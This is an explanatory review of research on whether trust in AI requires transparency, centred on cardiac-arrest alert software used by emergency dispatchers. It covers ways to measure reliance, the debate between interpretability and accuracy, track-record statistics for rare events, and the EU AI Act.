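# Does trust in AI require transparency? The evidence, and which explanations help in emergency decisions

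## What trust, reliance and transparency mean, and how calibration is measured

Trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's willingness to depend on an AI system when its failure could harm them. Many developers assume that people will trust only systems whose workings they can see, and laws and research programmes rest on the same assumption. Others think accuracy and a good track record matter more. The disagreement matters most in emergency work, where a person may have seconds to accept or reject a machine's advice and a wrong choice can kill. Settling it requires clear definitions, because researchers have used "trust" to mean several things and have measured them in different ways.

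An emergency dispatcher gathers information, judges how urgent the situation is, allocates resources and gives the caller instructions, according to the review *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* (2024). Suppose a woman calls to say that her husband has collapsed, and software analysing the call alerts the dispatcher to a possible cardiac arrest. If the alert is right, the man's heart has stopped and his wife should begin chest compressions at once. If it is wrong, it diverts the call from the real problem, such as a faint or a seizure, and may send an ambulance crew rushing to the wrong patient. The dispatcher cannot see the man and does not know why the alert appeared.

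*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system in Copenhagen, which Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested in a randomised trial, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*. Under the protocol that Amann and colleagues describe, a dispatcher who receives an alert asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and can then start resuscitation instructions or dismiss the alert as a false alarm. The software gives no reasons for an alert and no estimate of how likely the alert is to be right.

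### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the dispatcher's attitude towards the software. Trustworthiness is whether the software deserves that trust, judged by how it performs in the conditions of use, with real callers on bad lines. Reliance is the dispatcher's behaviour, meaning what she does in response to the alert.

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, trace the usual definition of trust to two older works. In 1995, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See applied the idea to machines in 2004, defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both definitions require something to be at stake, and Mayer and colleagues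 use the word "confidence" when nothing is. Much of the experimental literature fits these definitions poorly, because a volunteer who accepts a computer's guess in an online quiz risks very little.

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance do not always go together. A dispatcher may trust the software but ignore an alert because she has just heard the patient talking. She may distrust it but follow it because her employer's protocol requires her to. She may also trust software that does not deserve it. Visser and colleagues stress that trustworthiness influences trust without determining it, and that the user's expertise, personality and culture also affect trust.

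A service should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual chance of being right. When trust is poorly calibrated, people may follow wrong advice (overreliance) or reject correct advice (underreliance).

Software can classify most calls correctly even when most of its alerts are false. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest. The software raises an alert on 9 of those 10, and also on 30 of the other 990. It has classified 969 calls correctly, or 97%, but only 9 of its 39 alerts are true. That share, 23%, is the positive predictive value of the alerts, and rare events lower it even for good software. A dispatcher with calibrated trust would doubt most alerts but be very confident when the software raises none, because it misses only one arrest in those 961 calls. She would still have reason to act on an alert, since a 23% chance that a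 man's heart has stopped justifies the little time it takes to ask one more question about his breathing.

### Transparency, explanation and the formats of explanation

Transparency is any information about an AI system beyond its output, including its accuracy, training data, limits and reasons. An explanation is the part of that information that covers how or why the system produced its output. Amann and colleagues point out that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the field, counts transparency among the requirements of trustworthy AI but treats explainability as useful, not necessary. When a system gives no explanations, the group asks for other kinds of transparency, such as documentation of the data and open statements of what the system can and cannot do. So a person can hold that trust requires transparency but not explanation.

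Some kinds of transparency don't explain the system's reasoning. A track record is the observed history of a system's successes and failures in conditions like those in which it is used. A confidence score is the system's own estimate of the probability that a given output is correct. The dispatcher could have both on her screen and still not know which of the caller's words set off the alert.

A global explanation describes the whole model and may help an engineer or an inspector. A local explanation describes one output, and it is the only kind that bears directly on a decision made during an emergency call. People can read some simple models directly, such as a short decision tree. For a neural network, developers often use another algorithm to approximate the model and then explain the approximation, which may not match the original for every input. Faithfulness is the degree to which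 an explanation describes what produced the model's output.

An explanation format is the form that an explanation takes. These are the common ones:

- Weighted factors list the inputs that pushed the output up or down, with the size of each push. SHAP and LIME, two well-known explanation algorithms, can produce such lists.
- Heat maps colour the parts of an image, or the words of a transcript, that had most influence on the output.
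- Similar cases are past examples that resemble the present one, usually with their known outcomes.
- Counterfactuals state what would have changed the output: had the caller reported normal breathing, there would have been no alert.
- Written reasons are sentences in ordinary language, often the work of a large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from text to write answers and explanations.
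- A case summary sets out the facts without a recommendation and leaves the judgement to the user.

A case summary is not strictly an explanation, because it comes without a recommendation to explain. It is on the list because it competes with explanations for the same few seconds of attention. Written reasons call for some caution because they can be produced to fit a verdict already given. For an experiment on spotting fake reviews, *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) used explanations that ChatGPT wrote after being told the verdict. It was asked to explain in under 50 words why a review was genuine, or why it was deceptive.

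### Who has to decide, and what makes an emergency different

The dispatcher is an operator, as are clinicians, control-room staff and fire commanders. Operators decide about one piece of advice at a time. The people affected, here the patient and his wife, rarely choose the software and may not know it is running. The wife must decide whether to press on her husband's chest because a voice on the telephone tells her to. Employers decide whether to buy the system, how sensitive to make the alerts and what staff must do when one appears. Regulators decide whether a developer may sell the system, and on what evidence. The public decides whether to tolerate such systems, through politics and its willingness to cooperate.

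Regulators, employers, dispatchers and citizens need different information. A regulator has months and can read a validation study, and an employer can compare error rates at several alert settings. Neither learns much from the reasons behind a single alert. The validation study is no use to a dispatcher who first sees it in the middle of a call. A survey in which citizens ask for explanations is therefore evidence of what citizens want, and whether explanations help operators has to be tested separately.

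An emergency decision leaves little time. Amann and colleagues note that every minute without chest compressions lowers the chance of resuscitation, and that survival is unlikely after 15 minutes. Information is incomplete, because the caller in a cardiac arrest is always a bystander and the dispatcher knows only what the bystander tells her. Errors do serious and often irreversible harm. This applies to false alarms as well as missed emergencies, because an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to anyone else. The events are also rare. Confirmed cardiac arrests made up 0.7% of the calls that the software processed in the Copenhagen trial. Unaided dispatchers miss up to 25% of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (2025).

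When an event is rare, people get little feedback on whether they were right to trust an AI's advice about it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right went on to persuade them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that was always wrong. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and the one that was always right 38%. These were quiz questions with no lives at stake, but a dispatcher who meets a cardiac arrest in fewer than one call in a hundred, and who may not hear how the call ended, is probably more like the participants who got no feedback.

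### Why questionnaires and behaviour disagree

Researchers usually measure trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I believe in the system", and reliance by recording what people do. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue for keeping the two methods separate because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and a method suited to one measures the other poorly.

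Stated trust and reliance are only loosely correlated. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking with AI support, the correlation between stated trust and following the AI's recommendation was 0.425, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), stated trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far 223 dermatologists moved towards an AI's advice. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) described AI as shallow, weak at mathematics and prone to hallucination, yet relied on it heavily, while social barriers kept them from using the human experts they trusted more. These interviews show that people can rely heavily on a source they trust less, but not how common this is.

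Part of the reason is that a questionnaire measures trust in the system in general, whereas each piece of advice concerns a particular case. Operators also compare the system with themselves. Visser and colleagues cite a 1994 experiment by Lee and Moray in which operators did not use automation when they trusted it less than they trusted their own ability. The same moderate trust could therefore lead a novice to rely heavily on a system and an expert not to rely on it at all. Workload, convenience and an employer's rules can also change how people behave without changing how much they trust the system. Distrust can even make people examine the material a system provides more closely. In the fact-checking experiment, participants with lower trust made more use of the underlying evidence, and one of them wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

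Asking people whether their trust is well calibrated does not establish whether it is. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed 342 AI users in South Korea and found that those who trusted their chosen system more also rated their trust as better matched to its performance. Rehman did not measure how well the systems performed, and acknowledges that perceived calibration may differ from actual calibration. A satisfied user could give the same answers whether the system was good or bad. For this reason, the review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (2026) suggests judging explanations by whether they help users tell reliable outputs from unreliable ones, rather than only by whether they increase trust, as researchers have often done.

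### Two measures of reliance

The simplest behavioural measure of reliance is how often users agree with the AI, but this includes agreement that the AI didn't cause. For example, a dispatcher who has already recognised a cardiac arrest agrees with the AI's alert without having relied on it. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) therefore restricts its measures of appropriate reliance to cases in which the user's first answer differs from the AI's advice. The user answers alone, sees the advice, and answers again. If a question has only two possible answers and the user and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right.

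Schemmer and colleagues introduced a pair of measures for these cases in 2023. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found one or both measures in about half of them. In words:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that users correct after right advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right first answers that users keep after wrong advice.

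A perfect user scores 100% on both. Somebody who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and somebody who never follows it has the reverse. The shortfall from 100% measures underreliance for RAIR and overreliance for RSR.

In an invented example, an experimenter tests the same advice with and without explanations. In each condition, 50 users start with a wrong answer and receive right advice, and 20 start with a right answer and receive wrong advice.

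| Invented figures | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to right advice (RAIR) | 40 of 50 (80%) | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Resist wrong advice (RSR) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Follow wrong advice | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Gap between following right and following wrong advice | 20 points | 17 points |
| Right final answers | 48 of 70 (69%) | 51 of 70 (73%) |

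Final accuracy rises, and an experimenter who looked at nothing else would call the explanations a success. But the users have become readier to follow advice of any kind. The gap between following right and following wrong advice, which equals RAIR plus RSR minus 100%, shrinks from 20 points to 17. Reliance grew and calibration did not. (With only 20 cases of wrong advice, a real difference of this size could easily be chance.)

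Accuracy rose because the AI happened to be right in 50 of the 70 disagreements, so following it more often paid. Write *p* for the share of disagreements in which the AI is right. Accuracy across the disagreements is then

*p* × RAIR + (1 − *p*) × RSR.

The explanations raise RAIR by 12 points and lower RSR by 15, so they improve accuracy only when 12*p* is greater than 15(1 − *p*), which means the AI must be right in more than about 56% of disagreements. At 50%, the same explanations would lower accuracy from 60% to 58.5%. A service that chose the explained version for its accuracy would discover this only after the software's performance had declined. If a missed cardiac arrest is far worse than a needless ambulance, a service might reasonably accept more reliance on alerts, even with slightly worse calibration.

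Real experiments have produced the same pattern. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared explanations that list influential features with explanations that include examples. Examples raised RAIR by between 0.3% and 32.9% relative to feature lists, and lowered RSR by between 1.0% and 24.6% relative to no explanation. These wide intervals support the direction of the effects much better than their size. The pattern is also not universal. Raees and Papangelis, whose review runs to the end of 2025, list both example-based and feature-based explanations among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance.

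The dermatologists whom Küper and colleagues tested in 2023 mostly kept their first answers after seeing an AI's advice. They classified 24 images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw advice that was right on 19 of them, and could then revise. They corrected a wrong answer after right advice in 10% of cases (the RAIR, 139 of 1,384) and kept a right answer after wrong advice in 86% (the RSR, 487 of 569). They gave up a right answer in the other 14%, so the gap between the two switching rates, 10% minus 14%, was slightly below zero. Because they rarely switched whether the advice was right or wrong, the RSR alone would overstate their vigilance. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point to 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given 79%.

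The same study also used a finer measure, the weight of advice, which divides the distance a user moves by the distance between the user's first answer and the advice. For example, a move from 30 to 50 on a scale of 100, after advice of 80, scores 0.4. The dermatologists did better on this measure, moving slightly further towards right advice than towards wrong advice. Part of the discrepancy may come from the scoring, which counted undecided answers near the middle of the scale as wrong. Higher stated trust went with higher RAIR and lower RSR, as one would expect if trust makes people more willing to follow advice in general but no better at spotting bad advice.

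Measuring RAIR and RSR requires users to commit to an answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Asking for that answer first is also a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before accepting advice, so the procedure may reduce the overreliance it is meant to detect. Dispatchers make no such commitment, because the alert arrives while they are still forming a view. Studies in working emergency services therefore have to use other outcomes, such as how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognise and how quickly. The reviewed studies also differ from emergency work in their participants, since 20 of the 22 used novices.

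Both measures also require a right answer, which exists for a cardiac arrest and can be confirmed later from a registry. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibration suits only problems where the goals and options are fixed and somebody can establish what was correct. In their counterexample, an AI tool correctly directs a hiker in fog to the shorter path, but that path has no shelter from the coming storm. Deciding whether to evacuate a town, or how to divide too few crews among several fires, seems closer to the hiker's problem than to identifying a cardiac arrest, so a commander could follow accurate advice every time and still decide badly.

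## Arguments over whether trust requires transparency

The claim that trust requires transparency can be a prediction that people will not trust a system whose workings they cannot see, or a norm that they should not trust such a system even if they do. It can also mean that accountability requires transparency, because nobody can establish who was at fault when an opaque system fails.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. A dispatcher may trust unexplained alerts completely after working with them for a year. That would count against the prediction, but a critic could still think her trust unjustified. Her employer might also keep records thorough enough for an inquiry to assign blame for a missed cardiac arrest without knowing what went on inside the software.

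Much of the literature does not distinguish between the claims. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found a general assumption that transparency and explainability "build trust". Where the papers gave evidence, it was unclear when explanations build trust and for whom. Few of the papers examined whether the explanations were accurate.

### Will people trust a system they cannot see into?

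In *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021) named the usual form of the prediction the Explainability-Trust-Hypothesis, which holds that explainability is a suitable means of producing trust in a stakeholder. The reasoning is that a person who learns how a system reached an output, and finds that the process matches her own idea of a good decision, gains a reason to trust the system. The hypothesis does not make explanation a requirement, since there may be other means of producing trust. But some of the papers they quote go further, and one calls explainability a "pre-requisite" for practitioners' trust.

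By 2021 the experiments did not support the hypothesis in its general form. Some found that explanations raised trust, others found no effect, and a few found that explanations reduced it. Kästner and colleagues suggest several reasons why an explanation might not raise trust. A person's trust may already be as high as it can go. They may not understand the explanation, or may not be able to use it to judge the system. The explanation may also reveal a fault, in which case lower trust is the right response. Calibrated trust therefore requires that explanations not raise trust in bad systems.

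DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme in 2016. It wanted machine-learning methods that would produce more explainable models without losing accuracy, and it wanted users to understand, appropriately trust and manage the resulting systems. The goal was calibrated trust, so an explanation that led users to trust every recommendation would have been a failure. DARPA funded three technical approaches: altering neural networks so that they learn features people can recognise, building models with a structure people can read, and fitting a simpler model to the behaviour of a black box. It also funded psychological research on what makes an explanation work.

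The claim that trust requires transparency is false as a universal prediction. People depend on opaque systems all the time, and Visser and colleagues note that they often trust models that do not deserve it. The claim is more often true of regulators and employers, who can refuse to proceed until they have seen documents. The transparency they require is mostly the kind that a validation report provides. A dispatcher cannot insist on seeing documents before her employer installs the software. She will learn about it by using it, and her trust will probably depend on her experience of its alerts. Callers, like most citizens, can only choose whether to trust the ambulance service. Surveys and experiments are needed to find out whether explanations would raise that trust.

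### When is trust in an opaque system justified?

Kästner and colleagues think designers should aim for trustworthiness before trust. On their definition, a system is trustworthy to a particular person in a particular context if it works properly there and the person would be justified in believing that it does. A new cancer detector might therefore be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it.

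Kästner and colleagues assume an internalist view of justification, on which the oncologist's belief is justified only if she can bring to mind reasons for it. Explanations can supply such reasons. On an externalist view, her belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, whether or not she can say why the process is reliable. Much of the dispute between advocates of transparency and advocates of accuracy is a disagreement over which view is right. But internalism alone does not settle the dispute in favour of explanations, because a published error rate is also a reason that the oncologist can bring to mind.

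In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) treat trust as relying on a system without monitoring it. An explanation therefore fosters trust if it justifies the user's belief that the system is trustworthy and so leads the user to stop monitoring it. On this account, the Copenhagen protocol requires little trust in an alert, because the dispatcher checks each one with the caller. She trusts the software much more if its silence leads her to relax her own vigilance, but the software gives no explanation when it is silent.

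### The case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people seldom have to choose between a model they can understand and an accurate one. People can follow the form of an interpretable model directly, whereas a black box is either too complicated to understand or secret because a company owns it. Rudin objects to explaining a black box through an approximation, because a perfect approximation would make the black box unnecessary. If the approximation agrees with the black box only 90% of the time, a user cannot know whether a given explanation falls in the other 10%. Her remedy, as restated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), is to bar black boxes from decisions that deeply affect lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy.

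Rudin's evidence comes mainly from structured data, such as tables of ages, dates and measurements. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts were using to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms contain an error. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is just as accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Because the team could read the models, it found errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Rudin also criticises a chart in DARPA's announcement of the XAI programme that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, because the chart was not based on data and its axes had no units.

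One of her arguments is especially relevant to emergency calls. People often have information that a model lacks, and to combine it with the model's output, they must know what the model has already taken into account. Suppose the invented software from earlier, whose alerts are right 23% of the time, flags a call in which the dispatcher hears the patient gasping, and that gasping is five times as common in real arrests as in false alarms. If the software has not used the gasping, the dispatcher should raise her estimate of the chance of an arrest from 23% to 60%. If the gasping set off the alert, her estimate should stay near 23%, because the software has already counted it. She cannot choose between these figures without knowing what the software responded to.

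The main weakness in Rudin's case is that emergency calls are speech rather than tabular data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she argues that designers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the Copenhagen software as using a deep neural network to turn the audio into text and then a classifier to judge the text. Rudin's rule seems well suited to a triage score computed from age and blood pressure but poorly suited to speech recognition. For speech recognition, the rule itself would permit a black box if the deployer could show that no interpretable model performs as well. Writers on medicine have not settled how often that is the case. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity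 of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers and found them divided over whether explainability reduces accuracy.

Transparency can also expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons. Visser and colleagues cite an example from the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, in which an explanation revealed that a classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Something similar could happen in a dispatch centre. Suppose developers train software on recordings in which dispatchers, having recognised a cardiac arrest, tell the caller to kneel down and push on the patient's chest. The software could learn to detect those instructions. It would then score almost perfectly on the recordings but be useless in live calls, because it would raise an alert only after the dispatcher had acted. A transcript highlighting the words that most influenced the alert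 would quickly expose the flaw.

A defender of accuracy can answer that a proper test would also expose the fault. If developers played the software only the part of each call before the instructions, its performance would collapse. But somebody has to think of that test, and looking at the model's reasons often suggests it. This is a good argument for giving explanations to developers and inspectors before deployment. It is a much weaker argument that a dispatcher needs them during a call, when she would have to diagnose a design fault in seconds. A 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, found that organisations often used explanations only for internal troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

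### The case for accuracy

Alex John London makes the case for accuracy in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), arguing that doctors routinely make opaque decisions because medicine's knowledge of causes is still poor. He thinks the results of rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories offered to explain them, and that preferring a less accurate test can cause avoidable illness and death. Blackman and Veerapen quote others who point out that doctors prescribe paracetamol, metformin and many antidepressants without fully understanding how they work. The two reviewers treat London and Luciano Floridi as the figureheads of opposing camps. Floridi wants explicability to become a fifth principle of biomedical ethics, alongside autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. The 34 papers showed neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

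Critics reject the comparison with drugs on two grounds. Researchers often assume that a drug's effect in a trial will carry over to other hospitals, but a small change in conditions can make a model fail. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. The critics also point out that a doctor who prescribes lithium without knowing how it works still knows her own reasons for prescribing it. She can notice that hardly anyone of her patient's age took part in the trials and decide against it. If she follows an opaque model, she cannot tell how the patient's age affected the output.

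Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can still compare her patient with the people in the training data. They think open development and testing will reveal poor generalisation, and that an explained output can still be wrong. This answer concedes a lot, because it makes trust depend on knowing what data the developers used, which is transparency though not explanation. It also suits a clinic better than a control room, where the employer has to make the comparison before buying the software.

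Accurate advice also helps only if people act on it. In Copenhagen, the software detected more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, yet its alerts did not significantly raise the number that dispatchers recognised. Hildt suggests that the lack of explanations may have made dispatchers hesitate and that the many false alerts may have contributed too, but no study has investigated their reasons.

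*Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) supports London's position with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism. On this externalist view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, checks that the results are robust, the history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. Durán and Jongsma argue that explanation algorithms don't solve the problem of opacity, because a user would then need a reason to trust the explanation algorithm. They add that a justified belief about what is wrong with a patient does not settle what anyone should do about it.

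Reliabilism faces a standard objection called the generality problem. Every output belongs to many classes, and the system may be more reliable in some than in others. Suppose the software issues an alert about a caller with a strong accent on a bad line. It might be right in 97% of all calls, in 85% of calls from people with accents, and in some unknown share of calls from people with accents on bad lines. It is unclear which of these figures is the reliability of the alert. The problem arises in practice, since Hildt reports that the Copenhagen model had limitations with dialects, accents and callers who did not speak Danish. A reliabilist can sensibly recommend the narrowest class for which there is enough data, but choosing that class requires knowing which features of a call affect the software's performance, and an explanation might help to identify them.

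In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam criticize explanations themselves. A heat map on a chest X-ray shows which areas influenced a model's output, but not which features in those areas mattered. The doctor guesses the rest, and may well assume that the model used the features she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that existing explanation methods may help developers audit a model but cannot reassure anyone about an individual decision. They recommend thorough validation instead.

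Rudin makes the same complaint about heat maps. In her example, the map of the evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map for a transverse flute. But she concludes that developers should build models that don't need such maps, an option the "false hope" argument doesn't address. That argument is also about the methods of 2021, so how well it holds today depends on whether newer explanations do better when researchers test them against what the model did.

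### Explanation as a search that can run out of time

In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) use a mathematical model to argue that people sometimes cannot give an explanation even when they make the effort, contrary to what both camps tend to assume. In the model, an explainer and a listener each have a network of concepts. To explain a new concept, the explainer must find one that both already hold and lead the listener from there to the new one. Both are honest and want the same outcome, and the listener accepts any route that starts from a concept they already hold. But the explainer doesn't know which concepts they share and has to try them one at a time.

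Truong and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who asks how a diagnostic system works. The system is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. An engineer could compare this to the doctor's habit of seeking second opinions, and the doctor would understand at once. But the engineer may not think of that comparison, and may spend the consultation explaining the mathematics of optimisation instead.

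Let the explainer's network contain *N* concepts, of which the listener shares *K*. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the expected number of attempts is

*N* / (*K* + 1).

With 1,000 concepts, the explainer needs 100 attempts on average if the two people share 9 of them, and 10 attempts if they share 99. Each attempt takes time, and each failure is evidence that they have little in common. Suppose they start out considering every possible amount of overlap equally likely. In the model, attempt *t* then has a 1/(*t* + 1) chance of success if all earlier attempts have failed, so the chance falls from one in two on the first attempt to one in ten on the ninth. If success is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, it is rational to give up at about that point. Yet if they share 9 of the 1,000 concepts, the first nine attempts will all fail about 92% of the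 time, so two honest people would usually give up before finding a concept they share.

Truong and colleagues conclude that people must sometimes accept an AI's output on trust, when no explanation will succeed in time. They regard this as a poor substitute, since a person who only trusts an answer cannot adapt it or apply it independently. They also warn that LLMs can produce convincing but false explanations, which may win people's trust and lead them to stop asking for real ones.

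The model resembles an emergency call in that time is short, but in the model the search begins only when somebody needs the explanation. A service can search in advance, by finding out in training which formats its dispatchers understand and using only those. The conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Even if some trust without explanation is unavoidable, the model contains no error rates, so a dispatcher cannot use it to decide which system to trust. She needs evidence of how well the software performs to decide that.

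### What a track record can prove about rare emergencies

Suppose the software has processed *n* cardiac arrest calls and missed none. If its true miss rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of missing none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. The table applies this bound to emergency calls, assuming that 0.7% of them concern a cardiac arrest, as in the Copenhagen trial.

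| Cardiac arrests, none missed | Calls needed to meet that many | Miss rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 2,100 | above 18% |
| 35 | 5,000 | above 8% |
| 300 | about 43,000 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | about 430,000 | above 0.1% |

A dispatcher who takes 5,000 calls a year would handle about 35 cardiac arrests. If the software missed none of them, she could rule out only miss rates above 8%. That may still be enough for some purposes. For example, if unaided dispatchers miss 25% of arrests, 11 arrests in a row without a miss would show that the software does better.

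Short records that include mistakes are just as uninformative. If a user starts out thinking every level of accuracy is equally likely and then sees 8 right answers in 10, she can only place the true accuracy between about 48% and 94%, which barely includes the 50% expected from a coin toss. With 80 right answers in 100, the range narrows to between about 71% and 87%.

People who would base trust on a track record can reply that dispatchers don't have to rely on their own experience. A manufacturer can test its software on tens of thousands of recorded calls, and services can pool their results. This is a good answer for cardiac arrest, provided somebody publishes the failures as well as the successes, which is itself a form of transparency. It works less well for rare emergencies. Software that had given good advice in all three dam failures it was used for could still be wrong 63% of the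 time.

Pooling also still assumes that errors are independent, but errors tend to cluster. If 300 cases were 30 groups of 10 nearly identical calls, they would provide about as much evidence as 30 independent cases and would rule out only miss rates above roughly 10%. If one caller in twenty has a strong accent, 300 arrests include about 15 such callers, and a miss rate of 18% among them would be compatible with no misses in the whole sample.

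Changed conditions are a worse problem. A software update, a new telephone system or an epidemic that alters who calls and why can make the old figures worthless, and nobody could tell this from the figures alone. Understanding the system helps here, because someone who knows that it depends on the caller's description of the patient's breathing can expect more mistakes when the caller is in another room. But her prediction is only as reliable as the explanation behind it. A service can also get some of the same protection from a list of the conditions in which the developers tested the system and a continuing count of its misses.

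### Accountability and the EU AI Act

After a missed cardiac arrest, investigators need to know what the software did, what the dispatcher did, and whether the service had good grounds for using the software. They can learn this from logs, call recordings and validation reports, even if the software is a black box. Those records may not show why the software missed this particular arrest, which the manufacturer needs to know to correct the fault. Regulators can withdraw a system that makes too many errors, and citizens can vote against the officials who bought it, without knowing what caused the errors. The patient's family may badly want to know the reason, but they don't need it to hold the service responsible for choosing poor software. The dispatcher perhaps has the strongest complaint, because her employer may blame her for dismissing a correct alert when she had no way to examine the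 grounds for it.

Hildt, following Jenna Burrell, distinguishes three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, a reader's lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model. Explanation algorithms address complexity. A company that conceals its error rates can obstruct an inquiry even if its model is simple, and the remedy is disclosure.

Blackman and Veerapen add that people often argue for explainability as though software that only advises a person made the decision alone. They find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every unexplained tool. Their distinction depends on the person having a real choice. If protocol required a dispatcher to send an ambulance after every alert, the software would in effect be making the decision.

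The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes transparency a legal duty for much of this software. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 5(d) covers systems intended to "evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons". It also covers systems that dispatch police, firefighters or medical aid or set their priority, and emergency healthcare patient triage systems. The Act does not ban high-risk systems but subjects them to a specific framework of rules, as EENA's *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* explains to call centres. (EENA is the European Emergency Number Association.)

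Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), software that listens to a call and helps the call-taker spot a life-threatening emergency would be high-risk, but software that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords would not. The high-risk group seems to include a system like Copenhagen's. A wildfire forecast also falls outside the entry, unless the system is intended to decide when or where to send crews. A tool that shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them, falls within the entry but qualifies for an exemption because it presents facts and leaves the assessment to people.

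Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations that use them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Much of the transparency the article requires is therefore the kind of evidence that London and the reliabilists ask for, and it does not guarantee that a dispatcher will see a reason on screen. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, which could help a family after an emergency but not a caller during it.

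The duties in Article 13 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The European Commission notes that some triage software may count as a medical device. Systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. However, the 2024 text required systems intended for public authorities, which include many emergency services, to comply by August 2030.

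## What emergency workers, clinicians and the public say earns their trust

People usually tell researchers that they welcome explanations from AI systems. But when people must choose between an explainable system and a more accurate one, they tend to choose the more accurate one, at least in medicine.

### What intensive-care staff expect to want

For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024 about software that warns staff when a patient is likely to deteriorate. Eleven had used decision-support software, none of it AI, and the other three worked from paper charts, so all 14 were predicting what would earn their trust.

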